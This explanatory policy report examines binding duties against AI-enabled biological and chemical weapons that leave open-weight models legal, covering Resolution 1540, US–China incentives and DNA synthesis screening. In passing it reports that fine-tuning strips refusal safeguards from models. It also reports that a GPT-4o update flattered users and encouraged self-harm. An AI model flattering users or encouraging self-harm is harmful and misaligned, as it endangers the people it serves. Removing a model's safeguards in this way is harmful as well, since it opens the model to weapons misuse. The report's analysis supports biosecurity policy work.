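# Binding duties against AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons that leave open-weight models legal

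## What are open-weight models, and what would a binding duty against their misuse look like?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have published such models, and researchers, businesses and public bodies build on them. People who want help with a biological or chemical weapon can download them too. Governments that back open-weight models for industrial reasons are unlikely to accept a treaty that limits their release. They might instead accept a misuse obligation, which is a legal duty on states to stop people from using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. States would pass this duty on to companies and individuals. Much of the law it could build on is decades old and consists of two treaties and a Security Council resolution,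 none of which mentions AI.

### Weights, release and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and adequate hardware can run the model, and making a copy costs almost nothing. Training a leading model, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts.

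Developers choose how much access to give to their models. Some closed models can be used only inside the company. Others are available through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets outside software send requests to the developer's servers. Some APIs also let customers adapt the model. A model becomes open-weight when the developer makes its weights available for download. A few developers also release the training data and code, and fewer still drop all conditions on use. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the data and training code.

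Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular job by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a university can teach one a minority language that no large vendor serves well. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests, because that training only adjusts the weights and further training can overwrite the adjustments.

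### Why publication is final

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but every existing copy would have kept working.

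*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. This view carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops large open models. Hosting sites can still take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removal as a significant barrier to casual users but a weak one to determined people, who can find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted.

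After publishing a model's weights, the developer also can't see how the model is used. The operator of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and cut people off. An open-weight model runs on other people's machines. According to Tse and colleagues, its developer cannot detect misuse, trace it to a source or push a fix to every copy, since an update reaches only those who choose to install it.

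The remaining safeguards are those released with the model, and they are weak. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model privately can leave them off. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that users have already produced thousands of variants of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so tamper-resistant training can at best make removal laborious. Removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, looks more durable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which such filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But results vary, and one attempt to apply data filtering to gpt-oss had no useful effect.

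Closed models can lose their safeguards too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have stripped safeguards from an open model and, through a paid fine-tuning service, from a closed one. It argues that restricting weights therefore misses the underlying weakness. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training examples and withdraw the altered model afterwards, while a publisher of weights has no such control.

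The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which gives some protection against misuse for now. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly small models improve and hardware gets cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that first appears behind a company's filters may soon be available without them.

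Open release can still be the right choice. Open weights let hospitals and governments keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let poorer countries and laboratories use models they could not afford to train. Some safety research also requires direct access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

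### Biological design tools

Biological design tools matter here as well as language models. They are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein and DNA sequences. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (Smith, Rose and colleagues) describes them as narrow but highly capable. A language model works mostly in words, and can explain a scientific paper, help plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological design tool predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes a new one. For example, given a target in the body, it may suggest a protein that should bind there, which is useful for making drugs.

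The usual fear about chatbots is that they lower the skill an attacker needs. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including some frontier language models. Universities produced most of them. About 23% come with open weights, 58% with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data, while under 4% are available only through an API. These percentages are approximate because Epoch AI used language models for most of the cataloguing. An earlier survey of 57 leading tools found more openness. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report from it that 82.5% of the tools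 had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the ratings behind that class, with 13 of the 57 tools rated of high concern and another 15 needing case-by-case review. The two surveys count different things. Some form of openness is normal in the field, especially among the leading tools, but published weights are less common than the phrase "open source" suggests.

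Safeguards are rare outside the big AI companies. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models.

Laws written with chatbots in mind often apply only above a threshold of computing power used in training, on the theory that more computing power makes a model more capable and riskier. GovAI doubts that this theory holds for biological tools, and Epoch AI's figures support that doubt. The largest training runs for biology-specific models use about a hundredth of the computing power of those for frontier language models, and data seems to limit progress more than computing power does. The smallest runs took roughly a day on a single processor. A rule on the weights of such a small model would achieve little if its code and data were already public.

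The boundary between the categories is also getting harder to draw. An AI agent is a general model with software around it that lets it plan, operate other programs and carry out long tasks. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites early tests in which agents could select and operate biological tools, work that normally takes both biological and computing expertise. Evaluators who examine only the agent or only the tool may miss the risk of combining them.

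### The two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties commit never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes. Each party must also prohibit such activity on its own territory, but the convention has no inspectorate to check compliance.

The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans developing, producing, possessing or using chemical weapons, and it required states with stockpiles to destroy them. Member states must make the banned acts crimes for people under their jurisdiction. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants to check compliance.

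Both treaties rest on the general-purpose criterion, the principle that a substance is banned or allowed according to the purpose for which someone holds it. The chemical convention lists substances mainly to determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. An unlisted toxic chemical is still a chemical weapon if someone keeps it to poison people, but it is lawful in a factory if its type and quantity fit the factory's work. Neither treaty therefore needs to be amended to cover agents designed with AI. However, a file of weights is neither a biological agent nor a toxic chemical, so the criterion alone does not settle what a developer may publish.

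### Resolution 1540

The conventions bind the states that join them and reach private persons only through national law, which left a gap for terrorists. To close this gap, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 (Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*). The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which empowers it to impose binding measures against threats to the peace, so the duties fall on every UN member, including states that never joined the conventions. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) adds that the resolution does not authorise force, and that such resolutions make law much faster than treaty negotiations do, though many states disliked the Council legislating for everyone.

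Three operative paragraphs carry the main obligations:

1. States must give no support of any kind to non-State actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-State actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, and anyone who takes part as an accomplice, assists or provides money.
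3. States must set up domestic controls over "related materials". They have to account for such items and secure them, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, with penalties for violations.

A non-State actor here means any person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority in the activities concerned. The definition covers companies and lone individuals as well as terrorist groups, but not a government's own weapons programme, which remains a matter for the treaties.

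Each state can choose how to achieve the result the Council requires. Paragraph 2 calls for "appropriate effective laws" in accordance with national procedures, so a state may amend its criminal code or pass a dedicated weapons statute, and penalties can differ between states. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that states may also adopt whatever control lists of materials, agents and technology they consider appropriate. States report on their laws to a committee of the Council's fifteen members, which does not investigate or prosecute violations.

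The text does not mention AI. Paragraph 3 could still cover it, because "related materials" include technology that could be used to design or produce a weapon, provided that a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers that technology. At present, this seldom covers AI. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that AI is generally not controlled by itself, but only in connection with a controlled item, as with software written to detect faults in equipment that produces controlled materials.

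AI itself is awkward to put on an export control list. In 2020 the United States tried to control certain software for analysing satellite and map imagery, and defined it partly by the type of neural network it used. Companies objected that this described a common technique. Kim also sees problems with the rest of export control, because a buyer can fine-tune a civilian model for another purpose after the sale, and software crosses borders without going through customs.

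Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, concludes that the resolution does not account for intangible, dual-use AI. That is a fair description of paragraph 3 in practice, but it is too strong for paragraph 2, which requires states to prohibit attempts to build a biological weapon, whether the help comes from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. But the resolution places no specific preventive duty on the people who develop and publish models.

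### Four points at which a duty can act

New AI duties could take hold at different places between the training of a model and the making of a weapon.

| Where the duty acts | Plain example | Does open release stay legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A developer needs a government licence to publish a model above a set level of capability | Only with the licence |
| Testing before release | A developer must test a model for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities and send a regulator the results | Yes, unless a bad result blocks publication |
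| Physical inputs | A DNA supplier must check each order and customer before shipping | Yes |
| Conduct | Anyone who uses a model to try to make a weapon commits a crime | Yes |

A duty on weights, or weight restriction, forbids, delays or licenses their publication. It acts before release, because released weights cannot be recalled. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restriction as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

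Pre-release hazard evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer publishes or deploys it, can come close to a restriction on open weights. If the law requires only tests and a report, the developer may still publish. If a regulator can block publication because of the results, the duty is in effect a weight restriction, and governments that object to such restrictions will object to it too. A treaty would have to state whether regulators have that power. Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly required transparency about severe misuse risks, as California and the European Union do, and have seldom prescribed specific technical measures.

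Duties on physical inputs depend on a chokepoint, a step between knowledge and weapon that few suppliers control and where the law can require checks. The leading candidate is synthesis screening, or checking an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before making or shipping it. Chan and colleagues call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because it is where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. The supplier does not need to know whether the customer used a model, or which one. A screening duty therefore also covers designs from small academic tools that rules for large AI developers would miss. It does not cover chemical weapons, which would need a different chokepoint.

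Conduct-based rules prohibit or require acts by people, whatever model they use, and paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to have some. They put no burden on developers who publish in good faith. Such laws make attempt and assistance crimes, so the police can step in before a weapon exists. But the police have to learn of the plan first, and when the model runs on a private computer, its developer has no log of its use to give them.

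## Why are great powers unlikely to agree to limits on releasing model weights?

China and the United States both profit from open-weight models, and a country that limited their release would lose business to any country that did not. Both countries are permanent members of the Security Council, so either can veto a resolution that would impose such limits.

### What China gains

Chinese developers usually publish their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. In a September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many models. Eight of the ten most-used models there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of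 those eight. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and its customers probably care more about price than most users do.

Low prices explain much of this adoption. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.96 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two models are not equally capable, though, so these list prices overstate V4 Pro's price advantage. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

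Open release also eases a shortage of computing power. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department said in January 2026 that it would review some licences case by case. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model, and three days later it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that the company planned to publish the weights within days, after which other firms could run the model on their own machines. Moonshot would give up some revenue but gain users it could not have served. Heavy demand caused this shortage, but chip controls make such shortages harder for Chinese companies to fix.

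Influence over technical standards is harder to measure. Programmers who build on a model get used to its formats and tools, which gives its maker more influence when companies agree on common standards. Firms from both countries are already helping to develop shared tools. Tao reports that in October 2026, a Linux Foundation body that hosts shared software for AI agents added projects from OpenAI and Alibaba. The two governments are also seeking the same partners abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026).

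### What the United States gains

American companies make money from open models, including Chinese ones. Microsoft offers a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers, and Amazon offers one from Z.AI. Amazon also released its own large open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Chipmakers benefit whenever someone buys hardware to run a model. In August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that Nvidia was among the companies that objected when the White House considered banning Chinese open models.

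Federal policy has mostly moved in the same direction. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced AI developers in January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that by that July, a White House adviser's public statement suggested growing support for American leadership in open-weight models. That support has limits, as the White House did not include open-weight AI when it listed 15 technologies critical to national security in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Some people in the industry are also hostile to open-weight models. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calling a world dominated by them "a dystopian hellscape".

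The treatment of open models in a new federal testing scheme is better evidence of what the US government would accept. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. The White House showed companies the details on 4 August. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that developers of closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities were to submit them voluntarily, while American open-weight models were exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to add powerful open models to the scheme. The White House therefore seems more willing to test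 open models than to stop companies from publishing them.

### The order against DeepSeek

American officials have been more willing to act against Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence. By July 2026 officials were looking at milder options, such as purchasing rules and security warnings, according to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the department had not yet listed any Chinese open-weight developer over claims that Chinese firms had copied American models' abilities.

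On 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order rests on a 2018 law about supply-chain risks in federal purchasing. It also covers other companies' products that are built on DeepSeek's. It does not apply to the agencies' national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

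The US order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies still lets private businesses and individuals use them (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It also does not stop DeepSeek from publishing weights or anyone from downloading them. The order is a purchasing rule, which the government justified partly by the security of its data and supply chains. It does little to prevent the model's use for weapons, since anyone who wanted to misuse it could still run it at home.

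### How far behind are the open models?

Open models are months behind closed ones, though the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. A restriction would therefore matter more to both sides than if open models were years behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common scale. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model had 368 by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The comparison includes only public models, so the gap between open models and those companies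 run privately may be larger.

CAISI found a longer lag, of about eight months, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was comparing Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, but V4 Pro was open and was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the results of many tests, assuming that the chance of a correct answer rises with the difference between the two. Each model gets a single score, and 200 more points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some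 that were not public.

Other measurements fall in between. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in one popular index to predict when open models would catch up. He then showed that the prediction was unreliable, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. When the predicted day came, Raschka's measure still showed a three-month gap. Barry found a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

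None of these figures measures help with biological or chemical weapons. The closest are CAISI's science results, which show a smaller gap than its overall score suggests. V4 Pro solved 74% of a set of olympiad and doctoral-level science problems, against 79% for GPT-5.5, whereas on a hard set of cybersecurity challenges it scored 32% against 71%. Answering science questions is very different from making a weapon, but the overall lag of eight months could overstate the delay in biology and chemistry.

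### France, Britain and Russia

France is home to Mistral, a leading developer of open-weight models. It also hosted the February 2025 Paris summit, where 64 signatories backed a declaration endorsing open-source AI for the public. Britain and the United States did not sign. Britain has contributed mainly through testing. It hosted the first AI safety summit, and its AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on a joint British and American study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Britain might be easier to persuade than France because it has less to lose from a restriction.

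Russia has no model among the leaders in Raschka's comparison, so it has more to gain from downloading other countries' models than from publishing its own. A restriction would deprive it of this free supply, and it could veto one in the UN Security Council.

### The case for restricting weights

Supporters of restriction argue that a regulator can correct the mistake of withholding a model but not the mistake of allowing its release, because publication is final. Özcan and colleagues add that hardly anyone systematically tracks dangerous capabilities before release, so people may discover that a model has crossed a threshold only after it has spread. Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open model, but that is weak evidence that more capable ones are safe.

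Limits on releasing weights would also be relatively easy to enforce, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and a government can watch them far more easily than it can watch everyone who downloads the model. Licence terms are a poor substitute, because a publisher cannot make distant users obey them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models for that purpose.

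A restriction could also be narrow. Özcan and colleagues want tiered release, in which developers open a model once they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. This would preserve most of the benefits that advocates of openness describe. Mozilla's examples include a model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone and speech models for te reo Māori, none of which need to be near the frontier. Even a one-year delay in release would give governments time to tighten other defences, such as checks on DNA orders.

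There are also good objections to restricting the release of weights. A threshold set for large language models would miss many biological design tools. As costs fall, more companies will be able to train a dangerous model. Restriction also leaves people who need a frontier model dependent on a few suppliers, who can raise prices or withdraw access, and Mozilla considers freedom from that dependence the main point of openness. These objections weaken the case for a broad restriction more than for one limited to a few models with bad test results. A narrow restriction would probably reduce risk if every country with a capable developer joined.

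### Why no country wants to go first

Raschka's figures suggest that a country would achieve little by acting alone. If the United States had barred its companies from publishing weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better than any American open model, would still have been available in December 2026. The ban would have driven away Amazon's users but barely limited what an attacker could use. If only China had imposed a ban, Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi, would still have been available. In both cases, every model already published would still be in circulation.

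In a simple game that models this choice, two countries each decide whether to publish their most capable models. If neither publishes, each gains security worth *s*. If only one publishes, it takes business worth *m* from the other. If both publish, neither gains anything.

| | Rival holds back | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | *s* | −*m* |
| Country publishes | *m* | 0 |

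A country does better to publish if its rival does, because it gets 0 instead of −*m*. If *m* exceeds *s*, it also does better to publish when its rival holds back, so an agreement would need penalties to survive. If *s* exceeds *m*, both can hold back indefinitely, as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

Governments can see *m* in monthly usage figures, but they have to guess at *s*, which depends on uplift, or how much AI improves a person's ability to complete a harmful task. An attack, or convincing evidence that models had made one much easier, could change their minds quickly. The game also leaves out other countries that might release weights, and it treats the two sides as equals. In practice, a restriction would hurt China more, because its companies compete through open release while the leading American companies sell access to closed models. Chinese officials could reasonably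 suspect that a treaty on weights was meant to protect the American lead.

Both countries have some concern about misuse. Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The two governments also held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks in autumn 2026. Both might accept a duty that did not restrict the release of model weights.

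### Five tests for an acceptable duty

The government behavior described above suggests five tests that a duty would have to pass. No government has announced these tests as its terms.

1. It permits release. Both countries' companies have built businesses on open weights, and the White House at first exempted American open models even from voluntary testing.
2. It costs rivals about the same. A duty that falls mainly on open developers burdens China, and one that falls mainly on the most capable models burdens the United States.
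3. Each state enforces it at home. The United States is removing DeepSeek from its own agencies on security grounds, so it would hardly let Chinese officials supervise American laboratories, and China has the same reason to refuse American ones. Resolution 1540 already leaves enforcement to national authorities.
4. Others can check compliance without receiving weights or secrets. Anthropic has accused outsiders of extracting its models' abilities on an industrial scale, and the White House does not plan to publish its testing framework. Published weights are easier to deal with, since foreign evaluators can run the model themselves, as CAISI did with V4 Pro.
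5. Domestic precedents exist. Governments agree more readily to what their own law already requires. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike, though they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The EU also has rules for general-purpose models, open ones included.

A restriction on releasing weights fails the first two tests. It does better on the fourth because weights are published openly, so a breach would be obvious, but the parties would still have to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish. The tests measure only whether governments might agree to a duty, so even a promise to meet once a year and discuss AI, which would protect nobody, would pass all five.

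## How would a duty to screen DNA synthesis work, and how well does screening perform?

A duty to screen DNA orders would fall on the companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA, so it would leave every AI model legal. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. A US policy issued in November 2026 will require researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the United States, China, Britain and the European Union do not yet require every supplier to screen.

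### Why the customer's choice of model does not matter

DNA and RNA are chains of chemical units called nucleotides. A customer orders a chain by sending its sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. The sequence could have come from a public database, a colleague, a closed chatbot or an open-weight design tool on the customer's own computer. The supplier has the same duty to screen it in each case, so a regulator does not have to decide which models are dangerous or find out whether a customer has fine-tuned one. Unlike a rule on future releases, screening also covers designs from models that people have already downloaded.

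The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the best available chokepoint against biological attacks. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on it, and a small number of suppliers and countries make most complex genes. Some routes to a biological attack, however, don't require synthetic DNA.

AI design tools can make screening less effective, because most screening software checks for resemblance to known hazards and the tools can propose proteins that resemble them less. Legislators can write the duty without mentioning AI, but the people who maintain the software have to update it as the design tools improve.

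### What happens to an order

DNA synthesis screening is older than today's AI models. The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (HHS, 2023) set baseline standards for it, and the British guidance is similar.

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine. The supplier first checks the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the supplier needs to know who is ordering, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research purpose is plausible. A laboratory with a record of vaccine research should pass quickly, while a new company may have to send more documents.

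Next, software compares the order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that help a pathogen or toxin cause harm. The software checks both the nucleotides and the protein they would produce, and flags any match above a set threshold. *Beyond sequence similarity* calls this a rule-out test because it is meant to establish with high confidence that an order is harmless. In practice, it can rule out only known hazards and their close variants.

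Screening software will probably flag the vaccine laboratory's order, so a member of the supplier's staff reviews it. Software that looks mainly at which organism a sequence came from will also flag the many harmless genes in dangerous organisms. The reviewer considers what the sequence does and whether that fits the customer's stated purpose, and may ask for evidence, such as the university's approval for the project.

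Reviewers will spend most of their time on harmless orders even if the software is good. Suppose 10 of a supplier's 100,000 orders are dangerous. Software that catches 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag nine or ten dangerous orders and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged orders would be dangerous. The same pattern holds whenever attackers are rare. The false alarm rate therefore determines much of the cost of screening, and the customer check provides much of the information reviewers need to tell dangerous orders from harmless ones.

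If the reviewer is satisfied, the supplier ships the gene. Otherwise, the supplier refuses the order and reports the customer to the authorities, who can combine reports from several companies. The supplier also keeps records of the order, the check results and its correspondence with the customer. Auditors can use these records to see whether the supplier followed the rules, and investigators can use them to trace material after an incident.

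### What the new American policy requires

American companies began to screen before the government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private firms developed software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. The government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement, NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline.

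NSTM-6 places its main duty on buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". Benchtop synthesizers make DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

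The health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Companies can meet the requirements jointly, so a small DNA maker can hire another firm to do its screening.

The main changes from the 2024 framework are in how the government checks compliance.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
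|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence that suppliers must screen | 200 nucleotides, with a planned cut to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Quality of screening | Suppliers mostly vouch for themselves | NIST sets standards and tests screeners |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale, and the machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
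| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The lower length threshold subjects many more orders to screening. It also makes dangerous sequences harder for the software to identify, because a short sequence is less likely to be unique to a dangerous organism. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but thought its wording on length still left a weakness (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing a story in *Science*).

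The new reporting rule may be hard to run. If screeners send every flagged order to the FBI, most of the reports will concern legitimate research, for the reason shown in the invented example above. NIST still has to standardise the timelines and procedures, and it could reduce the problem by asking for urgent reports only when a customer fails to explain an order.

Benchtop machines need their own rule because a laboratory that owns one no longer has to place orders with a DNA company. Under NSTM-6, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and NIST must verify the conditions for limited offline use. The rule applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it. The gap will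 shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, but the policy sets no deadline for retiring the old machines.

Under the policy, the government can cut off funding immediately and bar a violator from federal money for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against a whole university or other institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so an institution that wrongly certifies its compliance takes a legal risk.

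NSTM-6 takes effect in stages over 340 days and comes fully into force in October 2027. By then, NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and build up a testing programme. Under the policy, these tasks depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is guaranteed. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or rely on the suppliers' own assurances again.

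Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Someone planning an attack is even less likely than a legitimate researcher to have a federal grant, and would encounter screening only if the supplier applied it to every customer. Many suppliers might do so to avoid running two procedures, but nothing requires them to. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

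This puts companies that screen at a disadvantage. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which firms that skip screening can charge less and deliver faster. A funding condition helps firms that screen win federally funded customers, but only a law that covers the whole market would remove the advantage of skipping screening.

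### Proposals to cover private buyers

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, a bill that would require every DNA supplier that sells to customers in the United States to screen, regardless of who funds the customer. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the bill would also set up audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get hazardous orders past a supplier. It would also have the government review its existing biosecurity powers to simplify oversight.

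The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both this bill and S. 3741 and wants their sponsors to reconcile them. The merged law it proposes would cover sales to foreign customers as well as American ones, while S. 3741 focuses on American customers. It would apply to DNA companies, resellers and makers of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NIST would test screening systems, including against AI-designed sequences. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again.

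A broad group called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in an open letter published on 3 June 2026 (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, whose staff helped organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and former national security officials. The AI executives had an obvious reason to sign, since the duty would fall on another industry. American DNA manufacturers also signed, which is better evidence that the duty is workable, because they would have to carry it out.

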